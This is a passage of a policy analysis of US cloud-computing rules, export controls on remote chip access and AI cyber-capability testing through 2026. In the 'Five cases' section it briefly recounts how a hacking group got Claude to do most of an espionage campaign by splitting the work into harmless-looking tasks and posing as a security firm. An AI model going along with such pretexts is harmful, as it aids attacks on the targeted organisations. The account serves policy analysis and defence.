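After an assessment, Commerce could recommend remedies. The proposal mentions measures against the risk that customers use the service to support cyber attacks, and the risk that they use it "to train a foreign-owned large AI model" that could help with such attacks. To address the first risk, a provider can check new accounts more strictly or respond faster to complaints. If a foreign company is lawfully training a model on the provider's machines, it is less clear what the provider should change, short of turning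 the company away.

Commerce could also review a single transaction, or a whole class of them, under its rules on technology supply chains. Those rules come from an emergency that Trump declared in 2019. They let Commerce block or set conditions on deals that involve technology from suppliers with ties to a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China and Russia. The usual concern is foreign equipment inside American networks. In a cloud training deal, the supplier is American and the foreign company is the buyer, so the rules would have been awkward to apply, and probably unusable if the developer was in an allied country.

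The strongest power, to bar or restrict accounts through special measures, still applied only to malicious cyber activity. A hacking group that trained a model for its own attacks might be subject to these measures, because the proposal covers a person with a pattern of obtaining services "for use in" malicious activity. Commerce would have needed evidence of that purpose from another source, since an AI report would contain only a count of operations, a chip type and similar details.

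Commerce also contradicted itself about when a special measure would begin. It wrote in the proposal's introduction that a determination would take effect 30 days after publication, but one clause of § 7.307 imposes the measure immediately and another gives providers 180 days before they have to act. A measure would expire after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

If the 180 days applied, a special measure would come too late to stop most training runs. Even the developer in São Paulo, with only 20,000 processors, would need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The delay matters less for the original purpose of countering cyber abuse, because attackers replace their servers within hours and no formal procedure could catch an intrusion in progress. Special measures were better suited to a reseller that served criminals for years.

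### The comment from Georgetown

Commerce received 522 comments on the proposal, according to Akin Gump. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, analysts at CSET, wrote one about the difference between the two duties.

Feldgoise and Dohmen found the reasoning behind the identity checks clear. They argued that Commerce had named an objective for the AI duty, to monitor foreign development of models that could assist cyber attacks, but had not explained the threat model behind it, meaning who might do harm and how.

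This was slightly unfair, because Commerce did warn in the proposal's introduction that foreign attackers could rent large computing clusters to train models that "assist or automate" their attacks. But it said little more about this, and the cost analysis made the point less clear. Commerce justified the rule there partly by quoting the 2023 order on fraud, discrimination, bias, lost jobs and weakened competition, although checking the identity of server customers would not help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

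Feldgoise and Dohmen mainly questioned why Commerce wanted to monitor training rather than deployment, the use of a finished model. Training can reveal that a model could cause harm, but the harm also depends on how people use the model, which is unknown until they start using it. Attackers may also not need to train a model. Criminals had recently used Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Feldgoise and Dohmen suggested that Commerce might target malicious activity more precisely by identifying where customers deployed dangerous models on cloud platforms, if this was technically feasible.

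That alternative would have been more intrusive than estimating the size of a training run. An attacker and a hospital can run the same downloaded model on the same kind of server, so a provider would need to know what each was using the model for. Still, Feldgoise and Dohmen were right that Commerce had left a gap in its argument. They asked it to explain how training leads to malicious use, or to name any other dangers it had in mind. With that information, companies could match their checks to the actual threat, and allied governments would have a reason to adopt similar rules.

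In the meantime, they advised Commerce to proceed with customer identification alone. They didn't expect it to stop all abuse but thought it would help with both objectives, because the same records could identify an attacker who rented servers to carry out an intrusion or to train a model. Commerce could work with providers to improve the requirements, build a website to receive their annual certifications, and later adapt the website for AI reports.

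They argued that the AI duty should wait until the United States had persuaded its allies to adopt complementary rules. Otherwise, allied governments might object on privacy and intellectual property grounds to Washington collecting information about their companies' models. Foreign developers could also avoid the reports by renting from non-American providers, in which case American companies would lose customers and the government would learn nothing about those developers' models.

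CSET's analysts wanted Commerce to set a threshold based on computing power if it did eventually require AI reports. They thought the proposed definition would cover most recent language models, because any model that can write computer code could potentially help an attacker. They called a computing threshold imperfect but probably the best method available, and said Commerce would have to keep revising it to catch dangerous models without flagging more models than officials could review.

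They also described a problem that revising the number would not solve. A developer may train a model several times, exceeding the threshold each time, and the worrying ability may appear only in the last round. Some abilities emerge only when experts test the model extensively, or after its release. An early report could therefore be accurate and still describe a model that did not yet seem dangerous. Commerce could ask follow-up questions, but without a new sign of danger it would have little reason to question that developer rather than another.

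### Five cases

The table applies the rule to five cases as if Commerce had finalized the 2024 proposal and kept the interim test for large models. GTG-1002, in the fourth case, is Anthropic's name for a hacking group that used the company's Claude models for espionage in 2025.

| Case | Identity check | AI report | Known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign intruder rents a small US server | Yes | No | Yes |
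| A French company trains a model on a US cloud | Yes | Yes, if the project meets the test | No |
| A Chinese company rents American-designed chips abroad from a US provider's foreign subsidiary | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| GTG-1002 uses Claude, which Anthropic hosts | Not for its use of Claude | No | Yes |
| A US laboratory trains its own model | No | No | No |

Trump's 2021 order was aimed at people like the intruder, and the identity record may help investigators even if he gives a false name. Biden's addition does not affect him because he does not use the server to train AI.

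The French company is the only customer in the table that the AI duty clearly covers, and it has neither hidden its name nor attacked anyone. The American government might learn of the project from the provider's report months before the public did, which is a benefit if the project is important. But the report might also have to list the company's security breaches over the previous four years, and the developer of a valuable model would be reluctant to give a foreign government that information. Feldgoise and Dohmen expected this kind of friction with allies.

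The Chinese company has a real counterpart in Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat. *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) described a five-year agreement, reported by the Financial Times, under which Tencent would rent about 100,000 AI chips in Oracle's data centres across Southeast Asia and pay around $2.1 billion in advance. Neither company had confirmed the deal. Tencent's executives had said that the company would use new computing capacity first to train larger models and then to run them.

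The 2024 proposal would have covered a deal like this if the seller were Oracle itself, even with the machines in Malaysia, because Commerce's definition of a US person includes an American company's foreign branches. Failing to report the deal could then have brought a civil penalty of up to $14 billion, twice the value of the contract. The rule would not have applied if a Malaysian subsidiary owned the machines and rented them out, because the subsidiary would not be a US provider.

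In an arrangement between these two, the American parent owns the machines and its foreign subsidiary sells the service. Commerce defined a US product as one that a US person owns or that operates on US territory, so the service would still be a US product. If the subsidiary held an account with its parent for selling the service, it might count as a foreign reseller and have to report through the parent. None of Commerce's four examples covers this arrangement.

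The interim test measures the computing power of a cluster in one data centre, and Oracle would reportedly spread the chips across a region, so the size of the deal would not show whether the test was met either. If the chips performed like H100s, Oracle would need all 100,000 in one place to reach the limit in 16-bit arithmetic. With the newer B200, about 45,000 would be enough.

Excluding foreign subsidiaries makes good sense for cyber attacks. Several companies had told Commerce in 2021 that the order concerned threats from American services. An attacker who rents servers in Malaysia also loses the advantage of traffic that looks domestic to American defenders. Renting abroad does not hinder AI training in the same way, because a chip does the same calculations in Malaysia as in Virginia. Commerce kept the exclusion for AI training without explaining why it was suitable there.

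The fourth case involved a serious attack and a powerful AI model, but the rule would not have covered the connection between them. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, which it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group, targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The hackers gave Claude small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told it they worked for a security company doing legitimate tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

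GTG-1002 did not train a model. It also did not rent IaaS from Anthropic by using Claude, because customers of a hosted model send it requests and do not install software of their choice on the provider's computers. If the group rented American servers for other parts of the campaign, the identity checks would have applied to those. Feldgoise and Dohmen's suggestion of monitoring deployments on cloud platforms might not have helped, because Anthropic deployed the model and the attackers were among its users.

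The last case falls outside the cloud rule, which is about foreign customers. A separate duty on developers in Biden's executive order covered the largest American projects until Trump revoked the order. The gap in the cloud rule is important because American laboratories have produced the models with the strongest published hacking results.

### What happens when customers leave

Companies warned Commerce in 2021 that special measures would cost them business because foreign customers could move to foreign providers. CSET's analysts raised the same problem about both the identity checks and the AI reports, but the effects are different.

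Identity checks that drive an attacker to a provider in another country still have some of their intended effect. American investigators may find him harder to trace, but he has lost a convenient base inside the United States. A reporting duty, by contrast, exists to give the government information, so it fails each time it drives an AI developer abroad, where the developer trains the same model out of the government's sight.

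By 2026 an AI developer could rent computing power from companies outside the United States. In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The Decoder reported that investors including a Singapore venture-capital firm had founded Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani had been renting older Nvidia chips to ByteDance since February 2025. The new hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion.

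If Aolani connected all the chips in one data centre, the cluster's theoretical peak would be about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.6 × 10²⁰ in 8-bit. That is close to the interim limit or above it, depending on the number format. But the 2024 proposal would not have required Aolani to report to Commerce, because it is not an American provider and, since it would own and operate the machines itself, it would not be a reseller of an American service either.

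The deal was also lawful at the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* explained that American export controls mainly regulated where companies shipped the chips, not who used them remotely. Exports to Malaysia typically needed no licence, and ByteDance was not on the government's list of restricted companies. Nvidia said it had reviewed its cloud partners before supplying them. BIS (2026) restricted such remote access in November.

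ByteDance and Tencent went to Southeast Asia because export controls kept the most advanced chips out of China, not to avoid customer identification, since that proposal never took effect. The two deals show that large foreign clusters are available, but not how many developers would change providers to avoid a report. A report is a much smaller burden than losing access to chips, so a company in France might well accept it to keep its existing provider. Companies with something to conceal would have the strongest reason to leave.

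Stricter rules can push customers further away from American suppliers. After the November restrictions, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, four people told Reuters (*Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs*, 2026). A developer that trains on Chinese chips in China is beyond the reach of both American cloud providers and American chip suppliers.

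CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, about the chip controls of October 2023, advised against restricting American cloud companies' services to Chinese customers. One reason was that the government had already dealt with the route that worried CSET most, Chinese cloud companies building data centres outside China. Aolani is an example of another route, in which a company headquartered outside China buys the chips and a Chinese company uses them.

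### The case for watching large models

Biden's concern about AI and hacking was reasonable, and evidence since 2023 has strengthened the case for it. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated break-in, which has no defenders. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

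These results support the premise that some large models can help attackers a great deal. The case for the rule on cloud providers also depends on foreign developers producing such models, training them on machines rented from American providers, and either using them for attacks or letting attackers obtain them. Mythos Preview and Astra are American models, so they provide no evidence about foreign customers. GTG-1002 used an American model through the model's developer, and the criminals in CSET's example used one they could download.

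Supporters of the rule sometimes describe the danger as including attackers who use AI models they didn't train. Lawfare's article on the proposal warned about a hostile country or group that is equipped with an advanced AI system "or that can access one through the cloud". But the reporting duty would cover only training, and an attacker can usually get access to a model without training one.

A better argument for including lawful developers is that a company with no interest in hacking may publish its model's weights, and attackers can then use the model without anyone's permission. In AISI's cyber tests, the best open-weight models were only months behind the leading closed ones. A report during training would let officials ask the developer how it planned to test and release the model.

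The argument is strongest for foreign developers that rent from American providers and train above the threshold, but there is little public evidence that any exist. The open-weight models with known compute figures fell well below 10²⁶ operations. The 2024 proposal also gave Commerce no power over a developer's decision to publish its weights. A friendly developer might answer questions and even change its plans, but only the provider would have a legal duty to respond.

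A hostile government might also train its own hacking model because American developers restrict theirs. That danger could grow as the restrictions become more effective. A large training run would be expensive and hard to hide from the provider, so a reporting rule might discourage a government from using American machines for it. A government that could afford such a run would probably prefer to use machines it controls anyway.

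### Identity checks by model developers

American AI companies have begun to check the identity of customers who want to use advanced hacking functions. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Security professionals verify their identity before using OpenAI's models for work that would otherwise look suspicious, and companies can request access for a whole team. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for legitimate security work such as penetration testing, in which a client pays experts to try to break into its systems.

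OpenAI restricts its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, more tightly than its other models. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI initially limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

These checks are closer to Trump's original idea than Biden's reporting duty was. A developer asks customers to identify themselves when they want something that could directly help an attack, and the record is available if they misuse what they get. The checks can cover Americans as well as foreigners, so developers do not have to decide who is foreign. The checks also apply to use of the model, the stage that CSET's analysts thought Commerce had neglected.

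A developer can also see more than a cloud provider can. It receives the customer's requests and the model's answers, so it can look for signs of an attack and close the account. Anthropic found GTG-1002 by monitoring how people used Claude, and banned the accounts it identified. This monitoring reduces privacy, because a developer may have to examine the work of many honest customers to find a few attackers.

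The hackers in that campaign only had to claim they worked for a security company. An identity check would have required them to prove it, or to steal or forge the identity of someone who could. A well-funded espionage group might manage this, as it might when opening a server account. None of these checks apply to people who run open-weight models themselves.

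## What replaced the reporting duty after January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked the 2023 order. Cloud providers did not have to change anything, because Commerce had never finalized its proposed rule. Over the next two years the administration again addressed foreign companies that rent American chips, but through export controls, which restrict who may obtain American technology.

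### What the revocation left in place

Trump did not revoke his own 2021 order, and in March 2025 he renewed the 2015 cyber emergency, which lapses each year unless renewed. The Commerce Department therefore still had to require identity checks for foreign customers, and it could still impose special measures on accounts linked to attacks.

The status of the 2024 proposal was less clear. When a president revokes one of the orders behind a proposed rule, the proposal remains pending until the agency finalizes or withdraws it, and Commerce seems to have done neither. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in an unofficial tracker, still listed the proposal as under consideration in April 2026 and recorded no step after comments closed two years earlier.

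To finish the rule, Commerce could have used Trump's 2021 order to require providers to verify their own customers' identities. Its authority to require the AI reports came from section 4.2(c) of the revoked White House order, so it would probably have needed a new instruction from the president to require them.

When Trump revoked Biden's whole order, he also removed section 4.2(d), which had ordered identity checks by foreign resellers. These checks had little to do with AI, but the section was the clearest instruction to close a gap in Trump's own framework.

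### Model weights as an export

Five days before the revocation, BIS had published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule also placed controls on the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used in 2023, unless the developer had published the weights.

The *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), affected cloud providers mainly by adding a red flag, a warning sign that an exporter must look into before going ahead. The red flag applied to any provider helping to train a model with controlled weights for a company headquartered outside the United States and 18 partner countries. BIS reasoned that weights are digital and easy to send abroad. If the customer exported them without a required licence, the provider might have aided the violation.

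The French company from the earlier cases would not have raised this red flag, because France was a partner. The developer in São Paulo would have raised it if its model passed 10²⁶ operations, even if it trained on only 20,000 processors, because the control on weights had no minimum cluster size. The Oregon company would still have had to work out how many operations its customer was running.

BIS never enforced any of this. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reported that Under Secretary of Commerce Kessler told BIS staff in May 2025 not to enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rescission also removed the control on model weights, so the red flag for cloud providers referred to a control that no longer existed.

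### Training for companies in China, May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued new guidance on AI training on 13 May 2025, as it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* explained how existing "catch-all" controls applied to training for parties headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Catch-all controls require a licence for an otherwise permitted export when the exporter knows it will serve a dangerous purpose.

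Suppose a distributor sells servers with advanced AI chips to a data-centre company in Malaysia. The distributor may need a licence if it knows that the buyer will use them to train a model for a company in Beijing, and that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The Malaysian company may need its own licence, even if it bought the servers to serve local banks. If it later lets the Beijing company train such a model on those servers, BIS treats the change of user as a transfer within the country.

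An American can also need a licence without supplying a chip, because the statement covers any support, contract or service that may assist the training. An engineer from Texas could need one to set up the Malaysian cluster for the Beijing company, if she knew what the model was for. Only this part of the statement could apply to chips that stay in the United States, since the other two parts require an export or a transfer within a foreign country.

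Read literally, the statement applies only if the supplier knows both for whom the model is being trained and how somebody will use it. A Chinese retailer training a shopping assistant would not trigger the controls, no matter how large the model. Under the 2024 proposal, an American provider would have had to report the same project if it met the technical conditions.

Some lawyers described the requirement more broadly. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* said that a licence might be necessary when a supplier knew that its chips or support would be used for training for parties in these countries. That caution has some basis, because BIS had determined that access to chips for training "has the potential" to enable military-intelligence and weapons uses. BIS also warned that, even if foreign companies had not broken the rules,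 it might add them to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods.

The statement set no computing threshold, so it had no number that could become outdated. But it made the provider's lack of information more important, because neither billing records nor power measurements can show who will use the finished model. BIS also warned companies not to "self-blind" to avoid a licence.

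In separate guidance that month, BIS gave suppliers a criterion that was easier to check. It recommended extra scrutiny of data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. Ten megawatts would power roughly 7,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of the server and cooling. Suppliers could use the threshold to decide which data centres to examine, but a data centre of that size might have no Chinese customers.

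### Rented chips abroad, November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent computing power from chips that the controls stopped them from buying. In October 2023 BIS had restricted exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly cover chips in data centres that rented computing power to such an entity. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand for these rentals, including ByteDance's in Malaysia.

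*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies at once, while the agency collects comments. BIS said the restrictions would make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. This purpose is much more specific than the one Commerce gave for the AI reports in 2024.

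A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies from the restricted countries. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which it calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation:

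1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP for an H100

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

TechCrunch reached the same figure, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the 8-bit speed used earlier, a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the limit. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would total about 108 times the limit.

The rule also applies after the chips are sold. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre bought chips for permitted customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. The rule covers operators who had no part in importing the chips, and it has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. Oracle's reported deal with Tencent could therefore need a licence,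 although the 2024 proposal might have missed it if a foreign subsidiary had been the seller.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. BIS threatened those that do not obtain one with "future export restrictions". WilmerHale noted that BIS had not identified which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

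#### Customer checks return

BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls a refusal to provide enough information a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. WilmerHale goes further, saying the supplier is then presumed to know of a violation.

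These checks resemble the identity programs of 2024, but the information they collect is more useful because whether the supplier needs a licence depends largely on where the customer is headquartered and who owns it.

Identifying the direct customer may still not be enough. Suppose a start-up in Singapore with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 H100s and trains a model for a company in Shenzhen. The data centre operator deals only with the start-up, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule extends beyond the direct customer to companies for which it trains or provides models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warned that operators might need information about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts might not entitle them to it.

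BIS also made an exception based on what the chips are used for. A supplier needs no licence if the data centre provides its restricted customers with computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement. Such a system ranks or suggests existing products or content, as an online shop does. A system that generates new content does not qualify. A data centre could ask ByteDance to promise to use the chips only to rank videos, but confirming this would be as hard as it would be for the Oregon company to study its customer's training run.

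#### The dispute over earlier deals

In the new rule, BIS said that some rental arrangements had already required a licence. WilmerHale reports that these include cases where a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. BIS said that companies should voluntarily disclose any violations.

Companies had reason to be surprised, because BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, since the provider shipped nothing to the user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) called BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". If BIS is right and ByteDance's existing rental in Malaysia used most of the data centre, the rental could have been unlawful, although reports in March had described it as permitted.

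Nvidia adopted a similar limit for its own sales. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported that the company would no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese firms. The limit is simple to apply, but a very large data centre could stay below 50% and still provide Chinese firms with far more than 12 million TPP.

### Bills on remote access

BIS's authority to regulate the rental of computing power is unsettled. Export-control law clearly covers shipping a chip, but a customer who rents one never receives it. WilmerHale pointed out that BIS had supported legislation to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests that BIS doubted existing law was enough. A court could still uphold the November rule on the ground that it controls what happens to exported chips.

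A bill before Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would remove much of that doubt by adding remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports and transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from a different location than the item, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

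This definition is broader than the November rule. It includes chips inside the United States and does not mention China, AI training or any amount of computing power. It also covers access on a reckless or negligent basis, although the bill would not lower the standard for criminal liability. Commerce would have to set the details by regulation and keep two congressional committees informed about the risk, the method and the economic effects, but it would not need their approval.

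The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. Four senators from both parties had introduced a Senate version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a month earlier, but by mid-November the Senate had passed neither. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* listed three chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. The Remote Access Security Act was not one of them. It will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

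Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, comes closer to the old reporting duty. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on 26 June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

A provider would report customers it found suspicious and would not have to report the French company. This is closer to how providers already handle cyber abuse, but it works only if they recognise suspicious training and choose to report a paying customer. Congress could also resolve the conflict with the Stored Communications Act that Salgado and Litt had identified by writing an exception into the Act, which Commerce could not do by regulation.

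### Testing models for hacking ability

While BIS worked on chips, Trump addressed AI models' dangerous hacking abilities in a separate order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026). It directed several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".

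The agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework around this test. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences.

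Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence or permit to develop or release a model. The restriction does not mention reports or prevent Congress from passing a licensing law. But the framework gives the government no power to demand anything from a developer that does not take part.

Unlike Biden's threshold, the NSA's test can cover an efficient model trained with modest compute and exclude a very large weather model. But the test cannot reveal a training project that the government doesn't know about.

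In another section of the order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. An intruder who rents a server could be prosecuted whether or not he trained a model. Commerce had tried to cover both the attacker and the model's developer through the cloud provider, but this order sets a separate process for each.

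### The instruments compared

The table includes two bills that had not become law by early December 2026.

| Instrument | Trigger | Target | What the supplier must know | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal, AI reports | Training of a reportable model | Foreign customers of US providers | That the training is certain or highly probable, and that the model meets the conditions | A report to Commerce; training can continue |
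| AI Diffusion Rule, cloud red flag | Help in training a model with controlled weights | Companies from outside the US and 18 partner countries | The model's training compute and the customer's headquarters | The provider must look into the risk of unlawful export |
| BIS statement, May 2025 | Chips or support for training linked to weapons or military intelligence | Parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau | For whom the model is being trained and its intended use | A possible licence requirement |
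| BIS rule, November 2026 | More than 12 million TPP at a foreign data centre or linked centres | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau | How much computing power they receive, including through others | A licence, or a report for a recommender system |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use that Commerce considers a serious risk | Foreign persons | Depends on later regulations | Controls that Commerce chooses |
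| Cloud Security Act | Suspected misuse | Foreign adversaries | Enough to form a suspicion | A voluntary report |
| June 2026 order | A result on a classified cyber test | Developers that take part | Nothing | Government access before release |

The November rule requires providers to work out the least. A data centre can use the contract to calculate how much capacity it rents to a Chinese company, without counting operations or distinguishing training from inference. But this simpler test also puts a Chinese bank detecting fraud on 1,000 H100s in Malaysia under the same control as a company training a frontier model. The provider needs to know what the capacity is used for only when a customer acts for somebody else or the supplier claims the recommender exception.

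The BIS threshold also covers much smaller projects. At 40% utilization, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, enough to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Because BIS counts the computing power that restricted companies receive, the amount at the limit will still train more capable models as training methods improve. But the limit starts far below the roughly 100,000 H100s of Biden's interim test.

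The rule covers some attempts to split a project across data centres, because it adds up the computing power of those that share work as a unified whole. Biden's interim test required one large cluster in a single building. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators might stay below the limit at every one. If it linked them to train a single model, the operators could be running "linked data centers". Lawyers describe the counting differently. WilmerHale writes of the access that restricted "companies" receive, while Katten writes of "a company", so it is unclear whether ten small Chinese customers in one building count together.

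The rule covers a narrower group than the 2024 proposal. It leaves out the French company, and also the developer in São Paulo as long as it rents computing power in Oregon. The Brazilian developer would face more scrutiny if it built its own cluster at home, because Brazil is one of five countries for which BIS now requires a licence to import advanced chips, with an exception for companies based in the United States. That requirement is meant to stop chips from being diverted to prohibited users, and it would not tell officials what the developer was training.

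The geographic coverage has also reversed. Commerce's 2024 proposal covered American providers but not their foreign subsidiaries, while the November rule covers data centres abroad. If a Chinese company rents a chip in an Oregon data centre, the chip is never exported, so the rental does not appear to trigger the new control. The catch-all controls of May 2025 might apply, but only if the provider knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. If the customer were training an ordinary commercial model, the provider would not need to get a licence or file a report, even though Biden had wanted American providers to report this kind of customer.
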